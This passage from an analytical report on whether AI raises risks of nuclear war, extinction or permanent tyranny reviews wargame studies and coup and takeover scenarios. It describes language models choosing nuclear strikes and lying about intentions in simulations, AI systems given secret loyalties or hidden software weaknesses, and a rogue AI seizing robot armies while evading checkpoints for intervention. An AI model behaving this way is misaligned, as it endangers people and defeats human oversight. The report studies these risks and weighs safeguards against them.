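Only the first route gives a machine part of the launch decision, and Maas and colleagues found that few states seemed interested in automating that decision. The other five would remain possible even if a president personally approved every launch. Maas and colleagues give no probabilities for the six routes, so their list is useful for finding weak points but not for estimating the total risk.

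Bad information is the way AI could make a war start or spread that has the clearest recent example. In the brief conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, false reports spread widely on social media in both countries and pushed both sides towards more aggressive positions, according to Keating. Both sides also used AI-assisted weapons. The conflict is evidence that AI can make a crisis more confusing, but it ended without nuclear use, so it isn't evidence that the confusion is enough to cause a nuclear war.

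### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models do when they play national leaders. In the best-known early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of the same model each ran an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

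GPT-4 and Claude 2 never chose a nuclear action. In the neutral scenario, which began without any conflict, nuclear actions made up 0.21 per cent of GPT-3.5's choices, an average of 1.2 across the eight countries in each two-week simulation. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 per cent of the time, and its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

These models are now several generations old. The experiment is still useful as history because it showed that models from the same period could behave very differently, and that their escalation was often sudden and hard to predict.

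Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, with two at a time leading rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both chose simultaneously from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, but could lie about it. The simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

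At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule caused the other two by pushing GPT-5.2's already extreme choices to the maximum. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions or forms of surrender. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

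GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all of those games against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six of eight. A safety test without a deadline would have missed this change.

The rules of Payne's game probably explain part of the models' aggression. The side that escalates further on a turn generally gains territory, and the gain grows with the difference between the two choices. A player that gets far enough ahead wins. A restrained player therefore tends to lose, and one facing certain defeat at the deadline has little reason not to gamble. The rules can't explain everything, because models playing under the same rules behaved differently. But they do make the 95 per cent figure a poor guide to what the models would advise a real president.

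A much larger test points to lower rates. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Most of these were threats, and the highest rate of actual nuclear use was 1.9 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

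The two results differ partly because one is a rate per game and the other is a rate per answer. The two players in Payne's experiment made about 31 decisions per game between them. If each decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in about 45 per cent of games. A low rate per piece of advice can therefore add up to a high risk over a long crisis. The remaining gap probably comes from differences in the models and rules, and from the way each side's escalation provoked the other.

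The models' answers were also unstable. They gave the same answer in all five repetitions on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike less often when the researchers asked in Japanese. A government that tested a model once, in one language, could easily get a misleading result.

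Aggression is not inevitable either. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players at first avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. This surprised the researchers, who then raised the stakes. They conclude that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation in other experiments.

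### War games with human players

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, has run games about AI with human players for several years. Keating played a senior Chinese official in one about a crisis over Taiwan. The players had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region. The system had been right 95 per cent of the time in tests but had never been used in combat.

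All the groups required a human to give the final order to fire, however dangerous the crisis became. In the scenario, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed American service members. The game therefore tests how people react to an AI accident, but does not measure how often such accidents would happen.

Schneider also worked on *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which compared people and models directly. In the study, 214 national security experts played a US–China crisis game in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models then simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. The models that were more capable overall were therefore no better at imitating the experts.

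The models were not consistently more warlike than the experts. In the first half of the game, they were more likely to order their forces to hold fire unless attacked, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. The players they simulated hardly argued with each other. Telling a model that these players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the players' choices, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to predict how particular leaders will behave.

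*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on an earlier set of games, in which 580 people played through a crisis where cyberattacks threatened nuclear command systems. Players who feared that their systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater dangers were that players with a cyberweapon became overconfident and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces, and that vulnerable players gave launch authority to lower-ranking officers or to machines.

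In a 2023 experiment, CSIS ran crisis games for people with at least ten years of national security experience and randomly varied what they knew about a rival's use of AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that this made no observable difference to their strategy. The result is some evidence that just knowing a rival has AI won't make leaders panic, though the experiment didn't test what happens when the AI fails.

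### What simulations can tell us

A simulation can show that a failure is possible. If a model that seemed cautious becomes aggressive under a deadline, an armed force that wants to use the model should know that. Planners can also use simulations to compare models, find wording that changes the models' advice and discover options they had overlooked. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's real value for nuclear strategy is in mapping the possible paths through a crisis rather than predicting which one will happen.

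We can't use wargames to estimate how likely a real war is. The designers choose the crisis, the options and the rewards, and there have been too few real nuclear crises to check the results against. Human players know that nobody will die. In most of the experiments with language models, the models made the decisions themselves, while a real government would be more likely to use one as an adviser alongside many people.

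The most useful experiment would put human leaders under time pressure, give some of them AI advice and others only human advice, and compare their decisions. The advice would include planted errors so that researchers could measure how often the leaders caught them. This would directly test how much leaders defer to AI, which games between two models cannot test.

### The expected cost of a small increase in risk

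Aguirre's calculation, introduced at the start, shows why even a weak mechanism could matter. The extra deaths to expect are the chance of a nuclear war, multiplied by the relative increase that AI causes, multiplied by the number of people who would die. With a 10 per cent increase, his lowest and highest inputs give:

0.5% × 10% × 1 billion = 500,000

20% × 10% × 7 billion = 140 million, or roughly 150 million

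These are averages over possible futures. In most of them there is no nuclear war and no one dies from this cause, but in a few the death toll is enormous.

The 10 per cent figure is Aguirre's assumption, and none of the experiments described here can measure it. The table varies that figure and keeps his other inputs.

| Effect of AI on the chance of nuclear war | Expected deaths, lowest inputs | Expected deaths, highest inputs |
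|---|---|---|
| Falls by 10% | 500,000 fewer | 140 million fewer |
| No change | 0 | 0 |
| Rises by 1% | 50,000 more | 14 million more |
| Rises by 10% | 500,000 more | 140 million more |
| Rises by 50% | 2.5 million more | 700 million more |

The calculation is a good reason to pay attention to small changes in the risk of nuclear war, but it is not evidence that AI increases that risk, because the same arithmetic would give an equally large benefit if AI reduced the risk.

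One way to estimate the increase is to count the events that could cause it. Suppose that AI causes six serious incidents between nuclear powers over 30 years, that one in 20 leads to fighting, and that one in 20 of those fights becomes nuclear. The added risk is 6 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1.5 percentage points. If the chance of nuclear war was otherwise 5 per cent, that is a relative increase of 30 per cent. If the odds at both steps were one in 50, the relative increase would be only about 5 per cent. These inputs are all invented, but people who disagree about the total could argue about each one separately.

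The death toll is uncertain too. Maas and colleagues report that American planners expected their 1962 war plan to kill about 285 million people in the countries it targeted, and that Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear planning, recalled projections of up to 600 million deaths worldwide. Both totals are below Aguirre's minimum of one billion, so his range seems to depend on famine after smoke from burning cities cools the climate, which some scientists dispute. With 285 million deaths, his lowest estimate would fall from 500,000 to about 140,000.

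### Reasons to expect a smaller effect

Zachary Burdette and colleagues at RAND examined six theories of how AI could cause a major war and concluded in 2025 that it probably won't. Their work is useful for testing arguments that describe a frightening chain of events but don't explain why leaders would let every step happen. A war needs a political dispute and at least one government that prefers fighting to the alternatives, and faster software doesn't create either of them.

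AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is less reassuring. It argues that arms races, miscalculation and machine speed are already making people more likely to start a nuclear war, even though no government is likely to let machines decide on a launch. The two views are compatible if AI adds to the risk without becoming the main cause of any war.

AI could also calm a crisis. Better analysis of satellite images might show that an enemy's troops are on a training exercise, or that its missiles have not moved. The specialists who met in February 2026 suggested using AI to maintain equipment, help verify arms agreements and find weaknesses in nuclear computer systems before an enemy does. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they noted that many risky uses have a safer counterpart. For example, using AI to combine early-warning data could raise the risk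 of an accidental launch, but using it to help analysts process ordinary intelligence could lower that risk.

But better information doesn't always help. Satellite images that reassure one government that no attack is coming might also show it where its rival's mobile missiles are. Information is most likely to calm a crisis when both sides have it and both know their own forces can survive an attack.

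### Keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch

According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying words, that people, not machines, will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan; the exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The best-known statement came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the principle together.

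These are political statements, with no inspectors to check them and no shared definition of control. A president with six minutes to approve a software-generated plan, based on a software-generated warning, would arguably still satisfy them. Russia's Perimeter system is partly automatic but still includes a few human operators, so Russia can say that people remain in control.

Rules inside governments may matter more than joint declarations, but they seem incomplete. In September 2025 Jon Wolfsthal, then at the Federation of American Scientists, said that as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command (Hirsh, 2025, *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*). Six months later, the Federation was still listing explicit limits on AI in launch-related functions among its policy options.

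A stronger commitment would cover the steps before the launch order. It could require that people see the original warning data, that at least two independent kinds of sensor confirm an attack, and that no AI system shortens the time available for a decision. Rivals could not easily verify compliance, but each government has its own reasons to adopt such rules, since a false alarm in its own system could lead to its destruction.

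## Judging whether AI weapons could end humanity or its freedom

Even the worst nuclear war would probably leave many people alive. Aguirre's highest figure, seven billion deaths in the first year, would leave about a billion survivors. That would be by far the worst disaster in history, but it would become an existential catastrophe only if something also killed the survivors, stopped them from ever rebuilding, or put them under permanent tyranny.

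Most writers on AI use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) accepts that philosophers also count permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia, but proposes keeping the term mainly for extinction. That would leave out inescapable dystopia, the outcome to which AI weapons could contribute most. Drones might work well for keeping a population obedient, even though they are poorly suited to killing the last few thousand people on Earth.

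### From billions of deaths to extinction

The table starts with a world population of 8.2 billion and assumes that the number of survivors grows by 1 per cent a year, slightly faster than the population grows today.

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Time to regain 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million | 230 years |
| 99% | 82 million | 460 years |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 930 years |
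| 99.99995% | 4,100 | 1,460 years |

Michael Vermeer of RAND thinks that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species (*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Scientific American). A weapon that killed 9,999 of every 10,000 people would leave about 820,000 survivors, roughly 200 times that many. Their numbers would probably grow much more slowly without modern farming and medicine. But even at a tenth of the rate in the table, they would recover in about 9,000 years, which is short compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

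The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill. Turchin expects that drones might never reach the most remote islands, and that submarine crews could stay underwater for six months or more. Even if drones could reach everyone, killing all but 4,100 people would take 14.5 drones per person, or nearly 120 billion in all, if the drones targeted people at random.

Even if some people survived a catastrophe, civilisation might not recover. An article for the Federation of American Scientists warns that small groups of survivors would be extremely vulnerable to later disasters. They might also be too far apart to find one another, or lose skills that only a large society can maintain. Some people argue that survivors could never industrialise again because the most accessible fuels have already been burned. Others doubt this, since survivors would inherit books, scrap metal and the knowledge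 that machines are possible. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of recovery, but a permanent collapse seems much less likely than a very long one.

### RAND's extinction study

In May 2025 Vermeer and two colleagues, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. Then they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count catastrophes short of complete extinction.

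The team chose three threats people commonly regard as existential and worked out what an AI would need to do to exploit each. The conclusions below are the ones The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes from the study, together with Vermeer's account of the obstacles.

| Threat | Conclusion | Main obstacle for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few warheads to reach everyone |
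| Engineered pathogens | Cannot rule out extinction | Communities that isolate themselves |
| Potent greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though AI's role is unclear | Producing enormous quantities in secret |

For the nuclear case, the team imagined an AI that had somehow gained the ability to launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People are too spread out for the explosions to kill everyone directly, and there are not enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI chose the targets that would burn most heavily, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

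A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. Vermeer thinks that engineered pathogens could probably come closer to killing everyone they infected, so the outcome would depend mainly on whether they infected everyone. Some communities would cut themselves off once they understood the danger, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. By then, most of the people who run power stations and data centres would be dead or in hiding. According to the study, the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down.

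Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction either, according to Vermeer, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the planet uninhabitable.

Producing that much in secret would be very hard. In 2018, researchers noticed from air measurements that someone was emitting about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying gas. Three hundred million tonnes is more than 20,000 times as much. This is a reason to doubt the scenario, but it doesn't rule it out, because the researchers took several years to notice the emissions and governments might respond slowly to a warning.

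Vermeer and colleagues concluded that an AI would fail unless it had four things:

1. The objective of causing extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as missiles or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

They consider it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. AI weapons matter mostly for the second, because a robot army is a physical system that can already kill. The weapons contribute little to the fourth, since a machine that can fight usually cannot repair a power line.

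### Nuclear winter and its survivors

RAND's nuclear conclusion depends heavily on what happens after the explosions. According to the US National Academies, several major studies in the 1980s warned that firestorms after a large nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the Earth for years. Harvests would fail far from any target, and hunger could kill more people than the bombs.

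Comparing the amount of ash with the amount from the asteroid impact does not show whether people would survive. A smaller amount might still starve a species that depends on farming. But many small animals survived the impact without being able to store food, build shelters or plan ahead, as people can.

Other evidence suggests that some people would survive a nuclear winter. The climate scientist Alan Robock, whose models predict some of the most severe cooling, thinks extinction is unlikely because people in Australia and New Zealand would have a better chance of surviving. Ladish (2023) argues that a few populations would probably survive even the worst nuclear winter, since people tolerate changes in temperature better than most mammals and have technology to help them. Ladish also thinks Robock's model probably overestimates the cooling.

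Survivors might be able to produce food instead of relying on what was stored. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* describes research on moving crops to warmer places, growing seaweed, building greenhouses and producing protein from microbes. This work suggests that humanity could physically produce enough food for everyone, and that the main difficulties would be distribution and trade. Both would be very difficult just after a world war, so billions might still starve. But extinction would require every community to fail, including those with farmland, fishing grounds and few people to feed.

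A reader of Ladish's essay *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* objected that even if humanity survived, a permanent loss of industrial technology might be an existential catastrophe, and would leave people unable to deflect an asteroid. The reader thought such a loss fairly unlikely too. Nuclear war therefore seems much less likely to end humanity than to kill billions of people.

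### What the RAND study leaves out

The study excludes collapse without extinction by design, so we can't use it to judge how likely an AI is to kill half of humanity or leave the survivors unable to rebuild. It also gives no probabilities and barely covers what would happen if an AI used several methods at once.

Vermeer and colleagues recognise that an attacker might combine methods. If three disasters in a row each killed 99 per cent of the people still alive, about 8,000 of 8.2 billion people would remain. In practice the number would probably be much higher, because a remote island that escaped the first disaster would often escape the next two for the same reasons. Combining methods is most dangerous when each reaches people the others miss. Turchin thinks drones could do this by killing some of the last survivors of a world war.

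The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such risks, makes a more basic criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In May 1940 a German air raid on Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control of the world in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to decide what to do with everyone.

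At the Rotterdam ratio, controlling a world of 8.2 billion people would take about a million deaths, which is this report's threshold for a global catastrophe. The comparison is only an illustration. The Dutch had already lost more than 2,000 soldiers in the invasion, and they surrendered to an enemy with a large human army that could occupy their cities. The occupation ended after five years, when other countries' armies defeated Germany. An AI would need a way to enforce its orders, and it could keep control only if nobody outside could take it back.

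The criticism still seems right about the order of events. RAND asked whether an AI could overcome human resistance while people were still free to organise. If the AI had already taken control, it would face much less resistance, and any method of causing extinction would be easier.

### Weapons that nobody has built yet

RAND's warhead count describes today's arsenals, but AI might help invent worse weapons. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* lists new weapons more destructive than nuclear ones among the ways AI could make a total war more severe. It adds that faster weapons research could make governments see the future as all or nothing, so that losing a technological race would seem as bad as losing a war.

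The limited evidence so far concerns design. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used drug-discovery software to propose thousands of potentially toxic chemicals. Turning a candidate into a weapon would take much more work, because someone has to make the substance, test it and use it. AI can speed up the thinking in weapons research much more easily than those physical steps.

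Even a new weapon that works would not necessarily make extinction more likely. A bomb ten times as powerful would do more damage to a city but little to help an attacker find people on an island. The most worrying inventions are those that spread or multiply by themselves, because the attacker would not need to make a weapon for every victim. Pathogens already do this, which is partly why RAND could not rule them out as an extinction threat. Someone who expects AI to create a new extinction threat should be able to explain how it would reach isolated people, even if its design is unknown.

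### Armies that cannot refuse

A tyranny is easier to achieve than extinction, because it needs most people to obey rather than die. But the people sent to enforce it can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, and commandos declined to storm the building where the plotters' main opponent, Boris Yeltsin, was holding out. The coup collapsed within three days. If the plotters had commanded enough obedient machines, the commandos' refusal would have mattered much less.

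*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could let a small group seize power. A head of state or a company could replace staff and soldiers with AI systems loyal to one leader. Someone who helped build the systems could give them a secret loyalty that the systems would act on only later. Or a few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI could use it to plan a coup, write propaganda or break into military computers.

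The army does not have to be large. Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. A plotter could therefore succeed long before machines had replaced most soldiers, if the remaining soldiers hesitated or could not reach the capital in time.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument about whole countries in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He imagines AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It might coordinate millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. He mainly fears that too few "fingers on the button" would be needed, so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

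Following everyone in a country would take an implausible number of drones. A small attack drone can fly for about 15 minutes. If it then needed 45 minutes to recharge, watching one person continuously would take four drones, and a country of 80 million people would need 320 million. That is 32 years of production at the 10 million a year that Ukraine claims. But a government that followed only one person in a thousand would need 320,000, less than two weeks of that output.

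The government would need good information to choose whom to follow. Amodei also worries that powerful AI could read and understand all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government. East Germany's secret police had about one full-time employee for every 180 residents and still failed to prevent the protests of 1989. Software could do much of the secret police's work with far fewer people, so surveillance might add more to a tyrant's power than drones do.

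Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying possible user, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies. He still wants democracies to have these tools, because he sees no other way for them to resist autocracies. This is the weakest part of his position, because a government that builds a robot army to deter a foreign dictator also builds most of what a domestic dictator would need.

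The AI researcher Yann LeCun accuses Anthropic of exaggerating risks to get rules that would hurt open models, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused it of fearmongering, according to The Decoder. Amodei denies this. Anthropic has a commercial interest in AI policy, but the argument that soldiers restrain rulers by refusing orders is far older than the company.

### Whether a tyranny could last forever

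A brutal government that falls after 50 years is not an existential catastrophe. The table shows how low a government's yearly chance of falling would have to be for it to last, assuming that chance stayed constant.

| Chance of falling each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A tyranny would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse to reach the bottom row. Robot soldiers would remove mutiny and make popular revolt much harder, but they would not stop the ruler from dying, the heirs from fighting over the controls, or the economy from decaying under bad decisions. An AI that kept enforcing a dead ruler's instructions might solve the succession problem, but only if the ruler trusted it completely and nobody could alter it.

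Foreign enemies are another common cause of collapse, so a permanent tyranny would be most secure if it ruled the whole world. Amodei replies that several empires could divide the world, each too strong to conquer and repressing its own people. That is possible, but rival empires would have reasons to sabotage one another and support one another's dissidents, so the arrangement seems less stable than a single world government.

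A dictatorship that lasts for generations is therefore much more plausible than one that lasts forever, though AI could help a dictatorship last considerably longer.

### AI taking over forces that people built

The same army could serve an AI instead of a dictator. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity, and that one of them, Jacob Coxon, wrote, "No other human activity poses this level of danger". They were concerned about rogue superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and no longer does what they want.

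Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, describe two ways such an AI might gain military power. It could insert hidden weaknesses into the software it writes and later use them to control military computers, or armed forces might hand over control to keep up with their rivals. In an open conflict, the AI could use whatever weapons it controlled.

Turchin adds that a large robot army lowers the level of intelligence needed for a massacre. An AI trying to exterminate humanity would only need to change the army's orders, rather than invent, build and distribute weapons without being caught. Turchin thinks that even a fairly simple malicious program might change the orders, and that a mistaken command or a hacker could also turn the army against people.

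A human coup could make an AI takeover easier. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily have people watch over it while it did so. The plotters would already have removed the soldiers and officials who might have noticed that the AI was pursuing a different goal. A dictator who came to power this way would be poorly placed to keep control, which is a good reason not to treat the two dangers as alternatives.

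### Machines still depend on people

A robot army needs fuel, electricity, spare parts and replacements. If it lost 10,000 drones a day, roughly the number used daily in the war in Ukraine, a stockpile of 10 million would last 1,000 days. To fight longer, the army would need mines, chip factories, power stations and transport, and people run nearly all of these today.

The need for human workers protects humanity from extinction better than from tyranny. An AI that killed everyone would lose the labour it depends on, whereas a dictator would keep the workers alive and could threaten them with the machines they maintain. Workers could still strike or sabotage the equipment, as people under occupation have often done, and a regime that depended on highly skilled engineers could not easily shoot them. But many governments have forced unwilling people to work for years.

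Advances in robotics would weaken the protection in both cases. Amodei expects powerful AI to speed up the development of robots and then to control them. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks generally capable robots may not be far off. But an AI could do without people only if robots could maintain the whole supply chain, including the factories that make robots and chips. Carrying boxes, or even assembling drones, is only a small part of that work. The drones in Ukraine are evidence of rapid progress in cheap flying weapons, but we can't infer from them that machines will soon be able to run an economy.

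Progress in robotics could make a long tyranny practical well before it allowed an AI to survive without humanity, because a dictator needs much less automation. If robots could handle routine repairs, ammunition and recharging, the regime would depend on far fewer skilled people and could reward them well enough to keep them loyal.

### Rival forces and divided control

Anyone who seized one country's army would still face the armies of other countries. Those countries have their own drones, and nine countries have nuclear weapons. Amodei replies that powerful AI might find a way around nuclear deterrence, and that countermeasures such as defensive drones would work only if the defender had comparably powerful AI. He also worries that the leading AI could help design its successor, so that its owner's lead would keep growing.

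His reply about nuclear weapons is doubtful, because disarming a major nuclear power would require several very difficult operations to succeed at once. But he also suggests that a country could fall to surveillance and propaganda without a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Nuclear weapons are even less useful against a coup at home, since other governments are unlikely to threaten nuclear war over a president's use of drones to stay in office.

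Inside a country, the best protection is to prevent any one person from controlling all the AI weapons. Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing control of military AI among several people and institutions, checking systems for secret loyalties, and training them to refuse to help with a coup. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive help oversee autonomous weapons.

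Suppose five officials must all approve the use of armed machines inside a country. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of joining a coup, all five would join once in 100,000 attempts. If the ruler had appointed loyalists, each with an 80 per cent chance of joining, all five would join about a third of the time. The number of officials matters less than who chooses them and whether the ruler can dismiss them.

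Military commanders may object that extra approvals would slow their response to an attack. That is a reasonable objection to requiring five signatures before intercepting a missile, but not to requiring them before sending armed drones into the capital. A government could impose strict rules on domestic use without slowing its air defences.

Software is a weakness in any such arrangement. Even if different institutions controlled different forces, a secret loyalty in the AI could affect every force at once if they all ran the same one. Whoever can update the software may have more power than the officials who formally control the forces. Using several suppliers would help, and so would keeping some human units that could resist the machines.

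### Whether a takeover would need weapons built in advance

Some researchers think an extremely capable AI would not need existing armies. Turchin says Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligence, assume it could create its own military infrastructure using advanced biology. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests it might also steal money and hire people, or persuade them to help. If so, banning robot armies would do little to prevent a takeover.

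Turchin replies that a newly dangerous AI might not have time to invent all this before people tried to stop it, so it would use the forces that already existed. That is plausible, though it assumes the AI would act early instead of waiting. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related objection, that people would have several chances to notice and stop a dangerous AI before it became too powerful. They call this "Checkpoints for Intervention". Robot armies could remove some of those chances, because an AI that already controlled them would not have to spend months gathering money, helpers and equipment, which someone might notice.

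AI weapons therefore matter most if an AI could take over an army of them but could not overpower humanity without it. Nobody knows how long AI would stay in that range. In the meantime, a government could make the takeover harder by keeping the army's controls off shared networks and making sure that people can physically disable the weapons. Both measures would sacrifice some of the speed that armed forces buy these weapons for.

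## Testing whether the danger grows with AI progress

Even if AI stopped improving today, factories could still build millions of drones, and nine countries would still have nuclear weapons. AI progress makes a danger worse only if it changes something that currently limits that danger.

### The case that each advance adds danger

Aguirre makes the strongest version of the claim, that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, will keep getting cheaper and more effective. He thinks physical limits leave a lot of room for improvement, since working drones could in principle be far smaller than today's. Change could also come quickly. Less than 20 years passed between the first nuclear test and the Cuban missile crisis, and he thinks a major military could develop a mass-killing swarm within a few years.

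He also claims that they will become less predictable, which is more surprising, since most machines become more reliable as engineers improve them. He argues that an enemy can exploit a weapon that follows a few clear rules, so armed forces will prefer weapons that improvise, even if they find them harder to predict. Better AI makes more improvisation possible.

Aguirre's critic replied that people have a poor record of predicting the effects of new military technology, and that defences could improve along with the drones. This is a good reason to check what AI changes on each route to catastrophe and what else limits the harm, though it doesn't refute Aguirre.

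### Better guidance, cheaper drones and fewer pilots

In Aguirre's example, an attacker spends $40 million on drones that cost $200 each including delivery, half of them succeed, and 100,000 people die. The table keeps the budget the same and changes the other inputs. It doesn't account for defences or the limit on how many people drones can reach.

| Change | Drones | Success rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
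| None | 200,000 | 50% | 100,000 |
| Every drone succeeds | 200,000 | 100% | 200,000 |
| Drone and delivery both ten times cheaper | 2 million | 50% | 1 million |
| Drone ten times cheaper, delivery costs the same | 364,000 | 50% | 182,000 |

Better guidance can only help up to a point because the success rate can't exceed 100 per cent. Production costs can keep falling until they approach the price of materials, so cheaper production could matter much more. But the last row shows that this depends on the cost of delivery. If each drone costs $10 instead of $100 and delivery still costs $100, the attacker's total cost falls by less than half.

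Better guidance makes a bigger difference when the initial success rate is lower. If 5 to 30 per cent of drones succeed, as the war in Ukraine suggests, perfect drones would kill between three and 20 times as many people. Some of that improvement may already have happened. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 each.

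If we take the middle of both ranges and Choussat's price of $500 for a drone, the module cuts the cost of each drone that arrives from about $3,300 to $1,070. Raising the share of drones that arrive from 75 to 100 per cent would save only another $270. A drone that arrives may not kill anyone, and Steckler adds that the strikes are still imprecise. But the figures suggest that cheap, fairly simple AI has already produced most of the available gain in getting drones to a place. AI could still get much better at finding people there without a pilot.

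AI also affects how many drones can attack at once, which the cost formula leaves out. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and soldiers told Steckler that a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. If each pilot flies one drone, 50,000 pilots can't launch 200,000 drones together, however cheap the drones are. Autonomy removes this limit, which is probably AI's most important contribution to the danger of a massacre. But once drones can reliably find people without pilots, further advances will have to add to the danger in some other way.

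### Batteries, parts and factories

A drone's computer and sensors add weight and drain its battery, so a smarter drone tends to be larger and more expensive. According to Steckler, the best image-recognition models that fit on small onboard computers perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that can reason about images are far too slow for battle. He therefore thinks the United States may end up with many cheap drones that need operators and far fewer large autonomous ones. Better chips and smaller models would ease this problem, and he expects sustained research could remove many of the technical limits.

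Factory capacity is a separate constraint. Ukraine's drone output grew at least tenfold between 2023 and 2026, mainly because of cheap labour, Chinese parts and the urgency of war. Drone production can evidently grow that much with little help from frontier AI (the most capable general models).

The American experience suggests that having advanced AI isn't enough to field autonomous weapons in large numbers. The United States has some of the world's best AI, but in 2023 it started a programme called Replicator to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years, and by the deadline it had delivered only hundreds. Most were a model that costs about $100,000. Steckler blames the shortfall partly on slow procurement and partly on weak manufacturing. China supplies more than 80 per cent of the world's commercial drones, and one manufacturer said that building drones in the United States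 is "literally 100 times more expensive" because weapons makers have to avoid Chinese components.

The AI boom can slow weapons production. A company that builds unmanned ships told Steckler that it competes for engines with the builders of AI data centres, who buy the same engines for their generators.

### How quickly armed forces adopt AI

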